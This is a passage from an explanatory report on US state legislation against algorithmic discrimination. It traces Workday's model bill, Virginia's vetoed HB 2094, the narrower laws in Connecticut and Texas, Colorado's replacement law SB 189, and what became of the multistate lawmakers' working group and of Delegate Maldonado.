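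The critics objected mainly to Workday's "controlling factor" test. The model bill's rules applied only to tools built, marketed or modified specifically to be the controlling factor in a decision. An employer could say that its managers made the final choice, and the bill required no independent audit that might show otherwise. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". The bill also gave workers no right to sue.

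Workday replied that the law should distinguish between decisions that AI controls and decisions by an informed person who uses AI and remains accountable. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool". A company can write these assessments about its own software. Workday had a direct interest in the outcome because Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, was suing it. He alleged that its software had led to his rejection from more than 100 jobs. Workday said the lawsuit had no merit.

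The evidence of Workday's influence is stronger than any the critics found against FPF. Maroney told The Record that Workday executives had sent him their model and that he had considered their ideas. At the time, key language in his bill matched the model nearly word for word. Another Workday executive had presented the company's vision to the working group on 1 March 2024. Maldonado's HB 747 also used the words "controlling factor", but The Record did not include Virginia in its list. A two-word phrase is not enough to show where she got it.

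Rodriguez chose the broader "substantial factor" test for Colorado, so Workday did not get everything it wanted. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, still opposed the bill. Its representative Kjersten Forseth told Fortune (2024) that the bill would give big companies "an extra boot to push down on a worker or consumer". In California, Workday endorsed a bill after lawmakers removed the public's right to sue.

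Both sides spoke at the public sessions in January 2025. Eight of the 15 scheduled speakers came from companies or their trade associations, including Workday, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Five, including Scherer, represented unions, consumers or digital rights groups. The other two came from Duke University and the Abundance Institute. Each speaker had five minutes, followed by up to ten minutes of questions. Maroney, as chairman, chose the speakers, some by lottery.

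Abbate called the model legislation "a thoughtful approach" but wanted it to be narrower. She asked lawmakers to limit the definition of algorithmic discrimination to measurable, demonstrable harm, tighten the meaning of "substantial factor", and restrict the attorney general's power to demand technical documents. Like the consumer groups, she warned that TRAIGA's exemption for systems with human oversight might create loopholes.

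Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, asked for nearly the opposite. She urged the lawmakers to ban algorithmic discrimination outright, write broad definitions and let individuals sue (EPIC, 2025). The Consumer Federation of America also wanted a right to sue, along with money for enforcement and fewer exemptions and legal defences.

In its *Letter on H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act*, EPIC gave its position on Maldonado's bill as "oppose unless amended". After the bill passed, the Consumer Federation of America described it as "full of loopholes, loose definitions, and more" in *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4* (2025) and preferred New Mexico's HB 60.

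The text of HB 2094 supports much of this criticism. The bill defined "substantial factor" so that the AI's output had to be the "principal basis" for a decision, meaning that nobody had reviewed the output or given it "meaningful consideration". That was close to Workday's test. A recruiter who rubber-stamped a hiring program's scores would not have exempted the program, but if the recruiter seriously considered the scores, the employer could have argued that the bill didn't apply. Virginia's protection would therefore have been weaker than Colorado's in the most ordinary hiring cases. HB 2094 also had the same flaw as the 2024 rewrite of HB 747: its definition of a consumer left out people acting in an "employment context".

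Virginia's legislators also weakened the bill as it moved through the General Assembly. Under the committee version of 27 January, deployers could claim the legal presumption that they had used reasonable care only if an independent third party had audited the system for bias. The final version dropped the audit, so deployers could qualify for the presumption with their own paperwork. Critics had found the same gap in Workday's model a year earlier. The two texts don't show who asked for the change.

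### A comparison of 1,804 bills

Researchers at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) later tested the claims about Workday on a larger scale. For *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025), they collected 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, and compared them with model bills from Workday, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and the American Legislative Exchange Council.

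Their software split each text into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words. It scored each pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other, so it could still detect a passage after small edits. The researchers called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 percent or more against it.

Nine bills met this test for Workday's model: three from Illinois, two from California, and one each from New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington. None came from Virginia, Colorado or Connecticut. Three came in 2023, five in 2024 and one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggested that press coverage and campaigning against the model might partly explain the decline. The numbers are very small, though, and the 2025 count covers only three and a half months. Lawmakers may also have started using Colorado's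 law as their example instead.

The Record had found Workday's language in Connecticut's SB 2, but the bill fell below the researchers' ten-sentence threshold. Both findings could be right, because Pham and colleagues used only the latest version of each bill, and Connecticut's Senate had amended SB 2 after The Record examined it. They also cut bills of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around their search terms. A ten-sentence threshold can also miss the kind of borrowing that worried Scherer, because a single definition can decide whom a law covers.

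The study cannot show what role FPF played, because the researchers had no FPF text to compare with the bills. They also did not measure how closely the Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut bills matched each other. Even a strong match would not have shown who copied whom. Pham and colleagues made this point about Workday's model, which became public only in March 2024. They did not know when legislators had first seen it, so legislators might have copied it in the similar bills from 2023, or Workday might have copied those bills.

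## What became of the bills, the group and Maldonado, March 2025 to December 2026

HB 2094 passed the Virginia legislature narrowly and largely along party lines. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, as Andrews noted in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* (2025), so the bill depended on the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin. He could sign it, veto it or send it back with amendments.

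### The veto in Virginia

On 19 February, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a national business lobby, asked Youngkin to veto HB 2094. The Senate passed the bill that day, and the House agreed to the Senate's changes the next day. The Chamber argued that lawmakers should rely on existing laws first, and that nobody in the General Assembly had checked whether the Virginia Human Rights Act and similar laws already covered the harms in question. It also complained that the bill, unlike Virginia's privacy law, gave small businesses no explicit relief. It cited its own finding that 98 percent of small businesses use tools that are "in some way AI-enabled", but that figure is weak evidence of what the bill would have cost them, since the bill's main duties applied only to high-risk systems.

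Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025 for much the same reasons. In *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), he cited existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel, and called the bill "especially onerous" for small firms without large legal departments. He predicted that Virginia would lose jobs and investment under the bill, but did not estimate the losses.

The argument from existing law was partly right, since the veto did not make any discrimination legal. But the veto denied Virginians the notices and impact assessments that the bill would have required, and Youngkin offered nothing in their place.

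Consumer groups did not defend the bill either. EPIC, which had opposed it as too weak, told Andrews that it was "pleased to see it vetoed", and a policy analyst at Consumer Reports urged lawmakers to aim for a stronger law. Maldonado had tried to accommodate both sides, whose views she described as "often diametrically opposed", but the bill drew organised opposition from both.

Maldonado replied to the veto by saying the bill would have ensured that AI "could not be used to discriminate" in housing, health care and education, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). She overstated the bill's reach, because its definition of "substantial factor" left out so many decisions. She had been willing to keep negotiating changes before the law was due to take effect in July 2026. A week before the veto, apparently expecting it, she told the radio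 program 1A that she was prepared to reintroduce the bill the following year. The House sustained the veto on 2 April, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025).

### Narrower laws in Texas and Connecticut

Capriglione had given up on the Colorado approach before the veto. Earlier in March, he replaced TRAIGA with a bill mainly about the state government's own use of AI, which also covered systems that discriminate against political viewpoints or incite crime. The version that Texas enacted prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Intent is hard to prove, and the rule would not cover a lender whose software turned down more Black applicants because of their addresses if nobody intended that result.

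At the start of 2025, Maroney's second SB 2 in Connecticut included mandatory impact assessments and a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Ned Lamont, the Democratic governor, had stopped the 2024 bill with a veto threat and was still sceptical. He said anti-discrimination law already applied to AI, and he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". The objection was awkward for Maroney because he had started the working group partly to prevent a patchwork.

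On the day of the Senate vote in May, Maroney first announced that he would turn the discrimination mandates into an incentive, protecting companies from punitive damages if they followed a recognised governance framework. By that night he had removed the sections altogether to win Republican votes, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. The remaining bill mostly required that people be told when AI was making a consequential decision about them.

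Governor Lamont opposed even that. His chief innovation officer argued that a state with 1 percent of the US population should not be among the first to regulate AI, CT Mirror (2025) reported. Lamont threatened another veto, and the House speaker never called a vote. Connecticut did amend its privacy law that year through a separate bill, SB 1295, which lets people opt out of having their data used for automated decisions about matters such as housing, insurance and employment.

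In 2026 Maroney finally got an AI law covering private companies, SB 5, which Lamont signed on 29 May. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) credited Maroney as one of the law's main writers. Much of the law concerns chatbots and children's use of social media. Its rules on automated decisions cover only employment, and they require employers to tell workers and applicants about systems deployed from 1 October 2027. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, noted that the law does not address "algorithmic discrimination".

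Maroney said SB 5 "shields residents from potential bias in the hiring process". The protection is indirect. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explained that the law requires no bias audit or risk assessment. But the law says using hiring software is no defence to a discrimination claim, and it lets courts consider whether a company tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test.

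### What other states did in 2025

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced algorithmic discrimination bills in 2025. By late March, those in Georgia, Hawaii, Maryland, New Mexico and Vermont had died or looked dead, according to Pluribus News.

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey for FPF, counted 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. About 11 percent of them dealt with high-risk systems or automated decisions, and only five of those got beyond one chamber. No state enacted a new stand-alone law of this kind. States instead amended existing laws, as Connecticut had done, or required companies to disclose their use of AI. Impact assessments and risk management policies became less common.

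The terms Colorado used to regulate AI spread more widely than the duties it imposed. Gluck and colleagues found the ideas of "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions" in new laws from Utah and Montana, both Republican-led states. This partly achieved the working group's early aim of common definitions, although the survey doesn't show that the group was responsible.

Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who supported the bills, blamed their failure on short legislative sessions and budget crises, and denied that opinion was turning. Gluck and colleagues put more weight on opposition from industry and free-market groups. Events in 2026 favour their view, because a short session does not explain why Maroney and Rodriguez both went on to sponsor narrower laws.

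### Federal pressure and the repeal in Colorado

The Colorado AI Act was the only one of the three sponsors' original bills to become law, and it never took effect. Colorado postponed its start date from February to 30 June 2026. By then the federal government had targeted it.

Congress can override state laws, but in 2025 it twice declined to do so for AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to put one in the annual defence bill also failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In it, he claimed that Colorado's law forced AI models "to produce false results" to avoid different treatment of protected groups. This was an exaggeration, since the law required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination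 and did not prescribe any output. Ropes & Gray noted that an executive order cannot preempt state law on its own, so companies would have to keep complying unless a court ruled otherwise.

CFO Dive reported that Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado's attorney general in April 2026, arguing among other things that the term "algorithmic discrimination" in the state's AI law was unconstitutionally vague. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

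Rodriguez introduced a replacement, SB 189, four days later. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The timing suggests that the lawsuit added urgency to an effort already under way. Legislators had been trying to revise the original law for two years. Polis, a Democrat, had wanted changes since signing it and, as EPIC pointed out, had even supported the federal moratorium.

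The table compares the duties in the two laws, using the signed text in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Duty | Colorado AI Act (2024) | SB 189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Run a risk management program, write impact assessments and review systems every year | Deployers | Dropped |
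| Publish a summary of systems and report discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Give deployers documents on uses, training data and limitations | Developers | Kept |
| Tell people before using the system | Deployers | Kept, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Deployers | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Let people correct their data and seek human review | Deployers | Kept, with review only where "commercially reasonable" |
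| Keep records for at least three years | Deployers | Kept, and extended to developers |

SB 189 applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers the same main fields as the old law except legal services. It applies to a system if the system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law names job applicants among the people it protects, which HB 2094 did not do.

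The large employer that uses software to score job applications would still have duties in Colorado. It would have to post a notice and, after rejecting someone, describe the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant could correct a wrong date in their work history but could not demand a correction to the score. Only rejected applicants who asked for one would get a human review. The reviewer would need the authority to overturn the decision and could not simply "default to the system output", which addresses civil rights groups' worry about rubber-stamping. Neither the employer nor the vendor would have to check whether the software was rejecting more Black applicants than white ones.

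SB 189 leaves that problem to existing civil rights law but gives some help to people who sue. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did, and a vendor generally cannot use a contract to make its customer pay for the vendor's own discrimination. Complying with SB 189 is not a defence. These provisions could matter a good deal to vendors, who might otherwise have left their customers to face lawsuits. But a rejected applicant would have to gather evidence of bias without an impact assessment.

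SB 189 largely exempts some of the most important users of automated decisions. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most health care providers and health plans are exempt except when they act as employers. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would need less than half the time of one extra employee.

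Colorado's law is still broader than California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's law also covers software that guides or assists it.

By October 2026, the attorney general's department had published draft rules for SB 189 and told companies that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber of Commerce that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. In late November, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

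Federal preemption had not yet stopped states from regulating AI. In April, Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's hope of overturning state AI laws "a distant goal". In June, Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that lawmakers of both parties were regulating AI anyway. Still, Colorado had removed the phrase that both Trump and xAI objected to most.

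### The working group without FPF

After FPF stopped convening it in February 2025, the working group turned to opposing the moratorium. In May, members were preparing an open letter against it, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator from Maryland, was contacting Republicans from Texas, Kentucky, Alaska and Montana who had signed the group's letter the previous December. Maldonado told Privacy Daily that the proposal served only business interests and that ten years was "outsized for the speed at which technology evolves".

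The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, as the group had wanted, but the letter probably made little difference to such a lopsided vote. Forty state attorneys general had also opposed the moratorium. Maroney, whose own bill had failed a few weeks earlier, welcomed the result in the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025), comparing state AI laws to "a neighborhood watch for computer programs".

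In September 2025, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy held the first meeting of a State AI Policy Forum, which looked a lot like the working group. In *The State AI Policy Forum*, Kshirsagar (2025) announced a neutral, invitation-only venue for legislators and their staff. A steering committee of legislators would guide the topics, a council of academics would advise, and meetings would follow the Chatham House Rule, as the working group's did.

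The Princeton forum seems to be separate from the working group. Kshirsagar, who announced it for Princeton, called it "inaugural" and did not mention the working group, and Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* described "a new multi-state legislative group". The contrary evidence is a blog post in which AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, said that Princeton had taken over FPF's convening duties and that Maroney's steering committee was still active. Princeton's own account is the better source. The forum may well have taken over the working group's role, and perhaps many of its members, without formally succeeding it.

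It is unclear whether the working group still meets. The last activity for which there is good evidence is the letter of May 2025, but the group met largely in private and could have continued without attracting much attention.

Lawmakers kept comparing notes. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) described a group on the messaging app Signal in which Democratic state legislators discussed their AI bills. The chat served some of the working group's original purpose but, unlike the working group, did not include Republicans. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California said it helped them find out whether lobbyists were telling them all the same things. Monique Priestley of Vermont said that sponsoring an AI bill could be "a very isolating experience" without it.

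### Maldonado's last session and her move to ITIF

Youngkin's term ended in January 2026, so he could no longer block a new version of HB 2094, but Maldonado does not appear to have introduced one. Her AI bills that year were more specific, like those in other states. HB 635 would have prohibited certain practices by AI chatbots, and HB 638 would have regulated data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information.

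Neither had passed the House by April, when Virginia Public Access Project's *Michelle Maldonado* still listed both as "In House". Three related bills had died: one on AI in mental health services, one on chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, and one requiring consent for the use of biometric data. Maldonado had more success with bills outside AI, such as those on gift card fraud and manufactured housing.

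Maldonado left the House of Delegates in May. In June she joined the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank on science and technology policy, as associate director of AI policy. ITIF quoted her as saying policymakers needed frameworks that "both address legitimate risks and support continued innovation". She had sought a similar balance with HB 2094.

Her work at ITIF has put more weight on innovation. In comments to the European Commission in June, she argued against limiting useful AI to prevent harms that other laws already cover. The comments were about copyright, but Youngkin and the Chamber of Commerce had used nearly the same argument against her bill. In July she asked Congress to narrow a bill on the theft of AI models. This doesn't prove that she changed her mind about discrimination, since none of the eight publications that ITIF's *Michelle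 Lopes Maldonado* listed from June to early November was mainly about it.

She came closest in August, in an article about which AI models should count as "frontier" models and face special rules. Maldonado argued that a fixed amount of computing power shouldn't define these models, and that the special rules should be reserved for models whose capabilities pose exceptional risks. She thought discrimination rules should depend on how people use AI. This is consistent with HB 2094, which applied to software of any size if its purpose was to make or heavily influence decisions about things like jobs and loans. But her position leaves open how much a law should require of the companies involved, since Colorado's SB 189 also depends on how people use AI and has no duty to prevent discrimination.
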